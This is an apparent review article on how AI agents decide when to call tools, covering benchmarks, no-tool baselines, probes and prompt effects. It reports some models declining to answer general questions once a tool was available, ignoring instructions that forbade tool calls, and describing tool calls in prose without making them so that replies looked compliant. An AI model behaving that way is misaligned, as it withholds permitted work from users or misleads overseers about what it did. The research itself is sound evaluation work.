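GPT-OSS-120B was poor at deciding for itself when to search. In a repeat of the entity task with a different search engine, Perplexity, searching would have helped on 173 questions, but the model searched on only 79 of them. Another 65 of its searches didn't help.

Cheng and colleagues found similar errors in their four small models, which made an unneeded tool call or skipped a needed one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of a set of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone, while Llama-3.2-3B skipped it on 75% of the problems it could not. On the factual questions, however, Qwen3-8B skipped more needed calls than it made unneeded ones. Because its errors differ between the two tasks, a single correction, such as a general instruction to call tools more often,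 would not fix both.

Cheng and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these could often predict whether a model needed the tool. Most of the mismatches arose later, when the model failed to act on that information. Better training might close this gap, which gives some hope for letting the model decide. For now, the gap is also a reason not to trust the model's choice, since a model can have a usable signal that it needs the tool and still answer from memory.

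Cost doesn't reliably limit how much models search either. Wu and colleagues gave models the price of each search and the remaining budget. Most searched less as the price rose but still overspent. All of them exceeded the budget when the prompt didn't state how many searches they could still afford.

Anthropic's guides for developers describe models calling tools both too often and too rarely, but give no figures. *Prompting best practices* says that wording such as "You MUST use this tool" may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call tools too often, and that developers should soften it. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that this newer model, at its lowest effort setting, searches less and answers from memory more often than its predecessor. It suggests raising the effort setting or adding a prompt explaining that familiarity with a name is no reason to skip the search.

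### Tool overuse

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) define overuse as a tool call that adds no information or that the model makes when it could have answered from its own knowledge. They call the second kind redundant, and they call a tool call irrelevant if the tool has nothing to do with the question. When none of the available tools fitted the question, leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time, and open-source models 62.5%.

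To measure redundant tool use, researchers sorted school math problems separately for each model, counting a problem as easy if the model solved it without tools in at least half of eight attempts and as hard otherwise. With tools available, accuracy on the easy problems fell from 99.3% to 95.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 98.0% to 86.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the hard problems, it rose from 11.2% to 17.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 11.9% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. These changes are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to set the baseline. A lucky run without tools would put a problem in the easy group, and the score would then tend to fall on a second try, with or without tools.

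Zeng and colleagues trace part of the problem to training that rewards only a correct final answer. Such training doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, and in their runs the number of tool-calling turns grew by 65%. When they also rewarded efficiency, tool-calling turns fell by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. Supporters of letting the model decide can fairly argue that many of today's bad choices about tool use come from rewarding only the final answer.

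Overuse may not explain all the losses on easy problems. GPT-5.2 averaged one call per ten easy problems, so at most a tenth of them involved a call, yet its score dropped by 4.3 points. Either more than two in five of those calls turned a right answer into a wrong one, or having the tool available changed some answers even when the model didn't call it.

### When an unused tool changes the answer

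Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested the effect of presence directly. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with one tool. In the weather subject, for example, the tool looks up current conditions. One question in a pair needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?"), while the other is general knowledge that the tool can't supply ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?"). Six models, all older than today's leading ones, answered under four conditions:

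1. the question that needs the tool, with the tool available;
2. the general question, with no tool;
3. the general question, with the tool available;
4. the general question, with the tool available, after the model has already used it for the other question in the same conversation.

The models received no instruction to use or avoid the tool. They answered 98.2% of the general questions correctly without the tool, but 63.5% when it was available. The last column shows the effect of an added instruction, discussed below.

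| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct after earlier tool use | Correct, tool available, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
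| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% | 83.6% |

Overuse, or making unnecessary calls, can't account for most of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, and its usual failure was to decline to answer. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It would get nearly full marks on a test that checks only whether a model leaves an irrelevant tool alone. Grok 4.1 Fast would do worse on that test because it made unnecessary calls in 16.0% of trials, yet it answered every question correctly. Unnecessary calls look like a large part of the cause only for Llama 3.3 70B, which called the tool in 76.0% of trials.

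A successful tool call earlier in the conversation had mixed effects. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they also lost 232 others. Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably random, but the fall from 98.2% to 63.5% is much too large to be random.

This complicates the comparison between free choice and a requirement. Offering a model an optional tool can do more than add an option, and it seriously harmed the performance of four of these six models. Requiring a call would not have helped them, because no call to a weather service returns the name of an instrument.

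Explaining the role of tools in the system prompt worked much better. Paturi and colleagues added four sentences saying that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer, and correct answers to the general questions rose from 63.5% to 88.0% on average. But on questions that did need the tool, the added sentences reduced GPT-OSS 20B's tool use from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Llama 3.3 70B kept calling the tool on nearly all of those questions, and its correct answers rose from 35.0% to 87.2%.

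## The case for tasks that cannot be solved without the tool

Some evaluators would change the tasks so that no model can solve them without the tool. A correct answer is then evidence that the agent called the tool, so evaluators don't have to require a call in the prompt or check the trace for one. Since every task needs the tool, the agent also isn't made to call it on tasks it could solve alone.

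The factoring task is easy to change in this way by using the product of two random 12-digit primes instead of two four-digit ones. A guess then has practically no chance of being right, and the model almost certainly never saw the number in training. A good factoring program still finds the primes quickly, but the simple program that worked for 6,340,427, which tries every possible divisor, would take too long to be useful. The new task therefore also tests whether the agent can choose a better algorithm.

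*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A factoring question that a model can answer from memory fails this condition as a test of tool use.

The content of a task can change an agent's behavior even when its tools stay the same. *The Library Theorem* (2026) tested a model that had to find entries through an index of 500. When the entries were unfamiliar numbers, the model looked them up and got every answer right. When they were encyclopedia entries, it often produced plausible answers from memory instead, and its accuracy was 43%.

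Only the people who write the tasks can make them unsolvable without the tool, because a developer can't choose what users ask. A test made up of such tasks also can't show whether an agent skips unnecessary calls. And the agent might still get the answer in a forbidden way, such as by finding the answer key.

### What a final-answer score mixes

Final-answer scoring combines runs in which the agent called the tool with runs in which it did not. Let c be the share of runs with a call, a₁ the accuracy in those runs, and a₀ the accuracy in the others:

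score = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀

Two very different agents can both score 70%:

| | Runs with a call (c) | Accuracy with a call (a₁) | Accuracy without (a₀) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 70% | no such runs | 70% |
| Agent B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 45% + 25% = 70% |

Agent A called the tool in every run and still got 30 of every 100 answers wrong. Agent B skipped the tool in half its runs. It gave 70 correct answers per 100 runs, 25 of them without a call.

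If the tasks are impossible without the tool, a₀ is zero. If both agents behave as before, A still scores 70% but B falls to 45%. The score also sets a minimum for c. Since a₁ cannot exceed 100%, an agent that scores 45% must have called the tool in at least 45% of its runs. However, an agent that calls the tool in 90% of its runs and gets half of those runs right also scores 45%, and can be distinguished from B only by its trace.

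The approach still works reasonably well if a₀ is small but not zero. If B got 5% of its runs without a tool call right, it would score 47.5%, and about 95% of its correct answers would come from runs with a call. In the original example, where a₀ is 50%, only 64% do.

The difference between a₁ and a₀ does not measure how much the tool helps, because Agent B chose when to call it and may have done so on the easier questions. The formula also counts perfunctory calls.

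### What a no-tool baseline can bound

An evaluator who has only final answers can learn more by also running the agent without tools. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks without tools and 75 with them. At least 35 tasks were then solved only with tools. The number is higher if the agent failed some of the original 40 when it had tools, as agents often do when a search misleads them.

```
solved only with tools, at least:   75 − 40 = 35
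solved only with tools, at most:   100 − 40 = 60
```

If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks without tools and 75 with them, the number it solves only with tools could be anywhere from 35 to 60. It is 35 if the agent still solves all of the original 40, and 60 if it solves every task it had failed but only 15 of the original 40. In general, if N% of tasks are solved without tools and T% with them, the share solved only with tools lies between T − N (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of T and 100 − N.

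Comparing the two runs task by task gives the exact share of tasks solved only in the higher-scoring run. In Pan and colleagues' image test, the runs averaged 57.8% and 60.1%. From those averages alone, the share could be anywhere from 2.3% to 42.2%. The individual answers show it was about 12%.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes no-tool baselines for BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. Each model had four attempts at each question, and the question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The last column below shows the bounds for two of the models.

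| Model | Without tools | With tools | Solved only with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5% to 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4% to 69.8% |

With tools, the models are only about three points apart, but MiniMax could answer more than twice as many questions from memory. It may often have searched to confirm a guess. On a related set of questions, more than half of each tested model's queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page.

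The no-tool baseline depends heavily on how strongly the prompt encourages the model to answer. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested a model without retrieved text under two instructions. When told not to guess, the model gave no correct answers on any benchmark. When asked for its best guess, it got 67% right on KILT, a benchmark built on Wikipedia, and close to none on the others. An evaluator who had only told the model not to guess would have concluded that all the benchmarks required retrieval.

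An agent that does nothing is another useful baseline. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes impossible requests that the agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses got credit for these and scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

### *ToolGate*, gate by gate

Questions that seem to need a tool can often be answered without one. In September 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, published *ToolGate*, a pipeline that tests whether each question needs a tool. It is unrelated to the call-blocking filter of the same name.

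Their tool is FEniCSx, open-source software that solves partial differential equations by dividing a shape into small cells and computing an approximate solution on them. An agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote 500 candidate questions, each with four answer options, a proposed answer and a script to compute it. One asks for an integral over a distorted mesh, to six decimal places. Each candidate has to pass three gates:

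1. **The script works.** It must run in the software and reproduce the proposed answer.
2. **Models without the software fail.** Each screening model sees only the question and the options, and answers three times with the options in random order. Two correct answers are enough to reject the candidate.
3. **An agent with the software succeeds.** It must write its own solution within 300 seconds, without seeing the script or the proposed answer.

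The researchers applied the second gate with three models in turn:

| Test | Candidates entering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script reproduces the answer | 500 | 22 | 478 |
| GPT-5.4 without software, reasoning off | 478 | 127 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without software | 351 | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5 without software, medium reasoning | 256 | 121 | 135 |
| GPT-5.5 agent with software | 135 | 5 | 130 |
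| Removal of exact duplicates | 130 | 2 | 128 |

Models without the software solved 343 (72%) of the 478 questions that had a working script. Other benchmarks that rely on instructions to task writers may also contain tasks that models can solve without tools. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), for example, told its writers that a task must require external data. A no-tool test can show whether the tasks meet that requirement.

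The third gate is necessary because models can also fail a question that is broken or too hard. *ToolVision* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing training questions for models with image tools, where a model that can't answer a question unaided may still fail with the tools. Its selection method therefore also requires the model to produce correct answers when it uses the tools.

Passing the second gate means only that three particular models failed to solve the task. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 disagreed on 167 of the 478 candidates. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning then solved 121 of the 256 that neither had solved, but only 49 of them with reasoning switched off. A fourth model, or GPT-5.5 with more reasoning, would probably eliminate more candidates.

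The surviving questions are also unsuitable for ranking the models used to select them. GPT-5.5 fails nearly all of them without the software and solves nearly all of them with it because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions with that pattern. Besides lacking the software, the model in the first condition gave a single reply each time, while the agent could work through many steps and correct its mistakes.

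Passing all three gates doesn't guarantee that a question's answer key is right. A later audit found the same error in the handling of FEniCSx data in 97 of the 130 questions that passed. The agent's answers had still matched the key, presumably because GPT-5.5 wrote both the original scripts and the agent's solutions and made the same mistake in both. On such questions, a matching answer may show that the agent ran the software, but not that it answered the question as written.

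### Answer positions and lucky guesses

Multiple choice makes grading simple, but it lets models score without doing the computation. In the original run, the options stayed in the order the generator wrote them. The generator put its proposed answer at C in 43.9% of the working candidates, and GPT-5.4, the only screening model at that stage, chose C in 66% of its calls. It was right 86.0% of the time when the answer was C and 29.4% of the time otherwise.

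The screen was therefore partly measuring a shared preference for an answer letter. It rejected 260 candidates as easy, but 191 of them no longer counted as easy after Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options. With the options shuffled, the screen rejected 127 candidates, so 58 of those must have changed from hard to easy.

Shuffling doesn't remove luck. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, and its chance of being right at least twice in three calls is:

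3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

Such a model would "solve" about 75 of the 478 candidates without knowing anything about the equations. The proposed answer was one of the two middle values in 80% of cases, so a model that picked one of those two at random each time would pass the two-out-of-three test on about 40% of the candidates, or roughly 191. That is more than either GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.8 solved. Many of the rejections by these two models, and much of their disagreement, may therefore reflect guesses. The 121 solved by GPT-5.5 with reasoning, 47% of the candidates it saw, are harder to explain by guessing.

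A lucky guess during screening only removes a usable question, but lucky guesses on the finished benchmark make a correct answer weaker evidence that the agent called the tool. If Agent B skips the software in half its runs and guesses correctly in 25% of those, it scores 57.5%, and more than a fifth of its correct answers are guesses. Asking for the six-decimal number without giving any options would prevent nearly all lucky guesses.

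### Other ways to exclude memory

*ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,530 questions meant to keep models from answering from memory. They cover material that the models of the time were unlikely to know, including recent flight records, Airbnb listings and an invented personal agenda. Without tools, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones correctly. The best systems with tools reached 43.1% and 8.2%.

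One part of the benchmark, a set of 100 school math problems, worked badly from the start. Zhuang and colleagues chose the problems because ChatGPT had got them wrong, but when they gave them to ChatGPT again, still without tools, it solved 26%. A tool-using system built on the same model solved 23%. A single failure is poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem, which is a reason to test each problem several times, as *ToolGate* does.

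**Invented entities.** *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the same collection of linked documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, for example, and Toronto becomes Metrovale, but the facts and links otherwise match. Without documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on questions with invented ones. The gap between the two scores shows how much memory helps, including when the model can search. For GPT-5-mini, a single round of retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap by 4.0 points. Alternating between retrieval and reasoning narrowed the gap without closing it.

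A question about something invented can still have a predictable answer. When2Tool, the benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, includes a chain of three lookups about a fictional river. The agent must find the river's name (the Ironflow River), then what gives it that name (iron-rich sediments), then the color of its water (reddish-brown). An agent that looks up the name could easily guess the other two answers.

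An agent can't work out the contents of a private database it hasn't seen. *E-Bench* (2026) sets tasks in simulated business products and leaves the state of the database out of the prompt, so the agent has to query it. The benchmark also removes the internal tools used to construct the tasks, and the agent must reach the same result through a series of ordinary product functions.

*LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, the models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp according to the full results, though the abstract says 25 to 40. Their ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last of 11 models on BrowseComp to sixth. People solved about the same share of both sets (30% and 31%), so the drop is probably due more to models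 being unable to answer from memory than to harder questions.

Adding or multiplying longer numbers without a tool takes more steps, while a calculator hardly slows down. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without code execution. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better, but it still made errors when it skipped the tool or copied the result incorrectly. A wrong answer on such a task therefore doesn't show whether the agent called the tool.

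### Stronger models wear the tasks down

All of these designs depend on what models can't do, which changes over time. MuSiQue, a benchmark from 2021, was meant to contain questions that models could not answer without the accompanying text. Gu and colleagues cite a later result in which Llama-3.3-70B scored over 26 out of 100 on it without any text. They also cite work suggesting that newer models may have memorized many of the math answers in ToolQA.

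A model that has never seen the answer to a task can sometimes solve it without the tool by reasoning for longer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models cannot multiply five-digit numbers without writing out their reasoning. With written reasoning, they can do it easily. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested multiplication of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 got 14.2% exactly right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, and its average response grew from 21 tokens to 8,749. The prompts forbade tools, but the researchers could not rule out hidden tool use by a proprietary model, so they treat the higher figure as an upper bound.

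So a no-tool baseline with reasoning turned down can make a task look much harder to solve without the tool than it is. An evaluator needs to run the baseline at the highest reasoning setting the agent will have in the real test, and repeat it for each new model, because Cheng and colleagues found that different models need tools for different problems.

Computation tasks are at least easy to make harder. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a task generator in which changing one number lengthens the operands. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, so going from 15 digits to 100 raises the count from 225 to 10,000. A calculator still returns the answer immediately, but the agent then has to copy its roughly 200 digits correctly.

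The choice of number in a task matters as well as its size, and random numbers would be safer than famous ones. The hard level of When2Tool includes the questions of whether 104,729 is prime and how many steps 27 takes to reach 1 in the Collatz sequence. A model could know either answer without computing anything, because 104,729 is the 10,000th prime and the answer for 27, which is 111 steps, appears in many introductions to the Collatz puzzle. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that the six models it tested averaged 15.5% across all the hard tasks without tools, from 6.3% for the smallest to 21.3% for Qwen3-32B.

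Questions about recent facts take more work to replace. *LiveBrowseComp* needed professional writers and several independent checkers for each question. Models trained after its release may know the answers. Replacing the questions prevents models from answering from memory but makes scores from different months harder to compare. For reproducibility, Zhu and colleagues instead recommend freezing a benchmark's environment at release and avoiding websites that change.

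Tasks that use private data or invented entities are the best at continuing to require the tool as models improve, because a model can't work out a randomly chosen database entry by reasoning. The data can leak into training sets, but an evaluator can generate more. However, these tasks usually make the need for a tool obvious. An agent asked for a stranger's appointment next Tuesday has little reason to think it knows the answer. It is more likely to guess when it sees a familiar name or a sum that looks manageable, but stronger models learn to solve those tasks without the tool. An agent could therefore do well on the tests that last longest and still skip the tool in everyday work.

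## Do models obey the requirement, and does it make answers more accurate?

A tool requirement can fail because the model doesn't make the call, or because it makes the call and answers no better than before. Testing for both failures requires tasks that range from easy to nearly impossible without a tool, and prompts that differ only in their instructions about tools. When2Tool, the benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, is the fullest test of this kind.

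### The When2Tool tasks and prompts

When2Tool has 18 environments, each with its own simulated tools and tasks. Fifteen have single-step tasks. The other three have chains of three steps, in which each result is the input to the next step. The environments cover three reasons why a model might need a tool:

| Reason | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers may be too large | 20 + 20 | multiply an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one |
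| The model may not know the fact | the capital of France | the year of a treaty invented for the benchmark |
| There may be too many steps to follow | the output of `print(2+3)` | the first free hour among 15 meetings |

Without tools, the models averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. Because they missed about three in ten easy tasks, a tool call on an easy task isn't always wasted.

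The six models were Qwen3 in four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. All are open-weight and well behind the leading models of December 2026. Each ran three times under each of five prompts:

1. **Mandatory:** "tool use is mandatory".
2. **Default:** no instruction about when to use tools.
3. **Necessary:** use tools "only if necessary".
4. **Sparing:** tools are "expensive, use sparingly".
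5. **Forbidden:** "do not use any tools", although the tools remain available.

In a second version of each prompt, the model first had to reason about whether it needed a tool, and then act.

### Mandatory calls on three-step tasks

The table shows accuracy on the 450 three-step tasks, with the total number of tool calls in parentheses.

| Model | Default | Mandatory | Forbidden | Mandatory, reasoning first |
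|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.2% (1,180) | 28.8% (1,438) | 26.7% (108) | 51.9% (841) |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.1% (1,719) | 76.1% (2,002) | 75.9% (13) | 83.5% (940) |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5% (1,503) | 88.0% (1,787) | 67.4% (384) | 87.3% (1,326) |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.9% (1,634) | 89.4% (1,797) | 70.1% (58) | 88.6% (1,306) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% (1,005) | 42.4% (1,288) | 34.3% (639) | 23.2% (1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4% (985) | 77.8% (1,243) | 36.7% (385) | 56.0% (0) |

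The mandatory prompt increased the number of calls for all six models. A calculation or a program takes one call, and a lookup takes two, one to search and one to open the document, so using a tool for every step would take about 1,800 calls. Under the mandatory prompt, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B came very close to that total, while Llama-3.3-70B made about two thirds as many calls. Even a total near 1,800 doesn't show that a model used a tool for every step, because extra calls on some tasks can make up for missing calls on others.

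Llama-3.3-70B gained the most from the requirement. Its accuracy rose by 15.4 points, or about 69 of 450 tasks, and it made 258 more calls. By default it had made too few calls on these chains, and the instruction corrected that. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were already using the tools on most steps. They gained half a point each, or about two tasks, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

Qwen3-4B was less accurate when tools were mandatory than when they were optional. It scored 76.1% with 2,002 calls under the mandatory prompt, 84.3% with 1,390 calls under "only if necessary", and 83.6% with 83 calls under "use sparingly". When tools were forbidden, it made 13 calls and scored 75.9%, almost the same as when they were mandatory. It could evidently solve most of these chains without a tool, and the extra calls may have given it more chances to make a mistake. This explanation is a guess,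 because *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* doesn't analyze the additional errors.

Qwen3-1.7B seems to have had trouble chaining tool calls at all. It scored highest, at 60.6% with 175 calls, when told to use tools sparingly and reason first. When tools were mandatory and there was no reasoning, it made more than eight times as many calls and was less than half as accurate.

### Single-step tasks and prompts that discourage calls

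Requiring tool calls makes less difference on the 2,250 single-step tasks, because the models already called tools on most of them. Under the default prompt, they made between 2,118 calls (Qwen3-4B) and 4,377 (Llama-3.3-70B). Making tools mandatory raised Qwen3-32B's total by only 6%, from 2,404 to 2,559. Llama-3.3-70B made too many calls on single-step tasks and too few on chains, so one general instruction could not have fixed both.

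The prompts that discourage calls are a useful test of how precisely models follow such instructions. "Only if necessary" had almost no effect, cutting calls by an average of 0.06 per task. "Use sparingly" cut them by 0.46 per task, but the models also dropped calls they needed. The study measures this as the accuracy lost for each call saved:

cost per saved call = points of accuracy lost ÷ reduction in calls per task

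On hard tasks, Qwen3-14B made 0.47 fewer calls per task with the sparing prompt, and its accuracy fell by 27.3 points, or about 58 points per call avoided. On easy tasks, it lost about 15 points per call avoided. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, since its accuracy on easy tasks rose by 1.6 points even though it made half a call fewer per task.

Forbidding tool calls didn't stop models from making them. Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls on the single-step tasks. On the three-step tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made more calls when tools were forbidden (639) than when it was told to use them sparingly (595).

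### When reasoning first stopped the calls

The worst failure occurred when Llama-3.3-70B was told that tools were mandatory and asked to reason before acting. It made no valid tool calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks and scored 42.4%, compared with 83.1% under the default prompt without reasoning.

The model described calling tools instead of calling them. A sentence such as "I will use the calculator to multiply these numbers" contains no structured request, so the harness has nothing to execute. Someone reading only the reply could easily think the model had obeyed.

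Requiring tool calls made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate. When it reasoned first and tools were forbidden, it scored 54.8%, 12 points higher than when they were mandatory. It made no calls in either condition, so the difference must come from the instructions. Presumably the model spent its replies on imaginary calls when tools were mandatory, and so worked out fewer of the answers itself.

Llama-3.1-8B failed in the same way. With reasoning first and no requirement, it made 2 calls on the 2,250 tasks, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The Qwen3 models kept making calls, but fewer. Under the default prompt with reasoning, Qwen3-4B's calls fell from 2,118 to 1,024, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.4%.

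A model can reason before a call and still make the call. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes a model further trained to write out its reasoning and then call a function. It reasoned first in all 240 test cases and made a call in 99.2% of them. However, strict format checkers counted many of its outputs as errors because reasoning text came before the call. A low measured call rate can therefore be partly due to the software that reads the output, as Gurram also found.

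### Rejecting an answer that comes without a call

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used questions about molecules to test a harness that rejects an answer given without a tool call, but only the first time. They also measured how often each model made at least one call, which measures obedience better than the total number of calls.

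One question gives a molecule as a line of symbols and asks how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) it contains. The model has a tool that counts them. Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of five wordings of the instruction and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, reached its token limit without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong.

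The table shows how often three models called a tool, averaged over the five wordings.

| Set-up | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls written as plain text, no enforcement | 84% | 50% | 89% |
| First answer without a call refused | 99% | 77% | 91% |
| Second description of the same tools | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| Model's own call format | 100% | not tested | 100% |

Refusing an answer once when the model hadn't called a tool nearly stopped Qwen3-8B from skipping calls, but Phi-4 still answered without a call in almost a quarter of runs. Rewriting the tool description worked better for Phi-4 than refusing its answer. The other two models called the tool in 100% of runs, without any requirement, when they could write calls in the format they were trained on. A developer whose agent skips calls should therefore check the format and the description before adding a stronger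 rule.

On these questions, more tool calls should mean more correct answers, because the tool returns the answer itself. When models called it, they were right at least 97% of the time. Phi-4 called it in half its runs and averaged 75% accuracy, which implies it was right just over half the time without it. If those rates held, calling the tool in 77% of runs would raise its accuracy to about 87%.

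An instruction that doesn't mention tools can also suppress calls. One of the five wordings asked for only the answer, a common request in automatically graded benchmarks. With that wording, the larger Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs, compared with at least 61% with the other wordings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the request, the model made calls under every wording. A developer could write "always call the tool" and "reply with only the answer" in the same prompt without noticing that the second may work against the first.

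### A signal of need inside the model

The prompts in When2Tool changed how many calls the models made but did little to direct those calls to the tasks that needed them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* therefore examines whether the models had the information to choose better.

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden states at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. They labeled each of 900 training tasks by whether the model had solved it without tools. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that adds up the numbers using learned weights and returns a probability that the task needs a tool.

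On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that the model failed without tools than to a randomly chosen one it solved. Guessing would give 0.5. The probes for the two Llama models scored 0.93 and 0.94, even though both models stopped calling tools when asked to reason about whether they needed them.

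Using the probe to decide when to steer the model toward a tool also worked better than asking the model whether it needed one. On Qwen3-4B, at about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the model's own answer, and 85.6% with the model's initial tendency to start a call.

"Already know" is a generous description of this result, because a probe can succeed by detecting large numbers or an unfamiliar name in a problem, even if the model isn't assessing its own ability. The researchers compared their probe with one trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold their probe did better, with 84.8% accuracy against 82.2% for a similar number of calls, but they say this doesn't rule out surface cues. The probe's AUROC fell to between 0.68 and 0.80 when it was applied unchanged to six sets of ordinary factual questions.

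Cheng and colleagues offer a possible reason why models don't act on the signal. Besides the probe for need, they trained a second probe to predict whether the model would call a tool. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. In the late layers, at the last position before the reply, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a strong signal of need could have little effect on whether the model calls a tool.

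### Acting on the signal with a prefilled sentence

The method in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, called Probe&Prefill, acts on the probe's result by writing the first sentence of the model's reply. The developer sets a threshold, and the harness chooses between two openings:

```
probability of need below the threshold:
    "I can solve this directly without using a tool."
probability at or above the threshold:
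    "I need to use a tool for this question."
```

The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. A higher threshold leads to fewer calls. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task, but the developer needs access to the hidden states, which rules out most proprietary models.

At a threshold of 0.5, the method cut single-step calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. (The project's web page still gives an earlier figure of 48%.) The averages cover very different results:

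| Model | Default | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% (2,709 calls) | 88.3% (2,128) |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% (2,118) | 88.5% (1,309) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% (2,211) | 92.4% (1,227) |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% (2,404) | 90.1% (1,155) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% (3,708) | 69.7% (2,381) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% (4,377) | 88.3% (2,871) |

Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points, and Llama-3.3-70B's gain of 5 points offsets much of that in the average. The probe probably didn't cause this gain. The researchers raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which should have changed the opening sentence on many tasks, but Llama-3.3-70B made nearly the same number of calls and still scored between 88.3% and 89.2%. Its behavior largely didn't depend on which sentence it received, so starting with either sentence may have helped.

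On the three-step tasks, the same method, which puts a sentence at the start of the model's reply, made the Llama models call tools more often. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% with 1,361 calls at the lowest threshold, compared with 42.4% and 1,288 calls under the mandatory prompt. The number of calls was similar, so most of the improvement must have come from which calls the model made or how it used them.

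### How a prompt starts or suppresses a call

The probe predicts whether a model needs a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) investigates what makes a model call one. The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. In this setup, a special marker at the start of the reply shows that the model has begun a call.

They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, the model called the tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model replied in text. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the verb had this effect. For 300 of them, they subtracted the hidden state under the "discuss" type of verb from the hidden state under the "write" type, at one layer and at the last position of the prompt. The average difference is what they call the tool-call vector:

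tool-call vector = average of (state with an action verb − state with an analysis verb)

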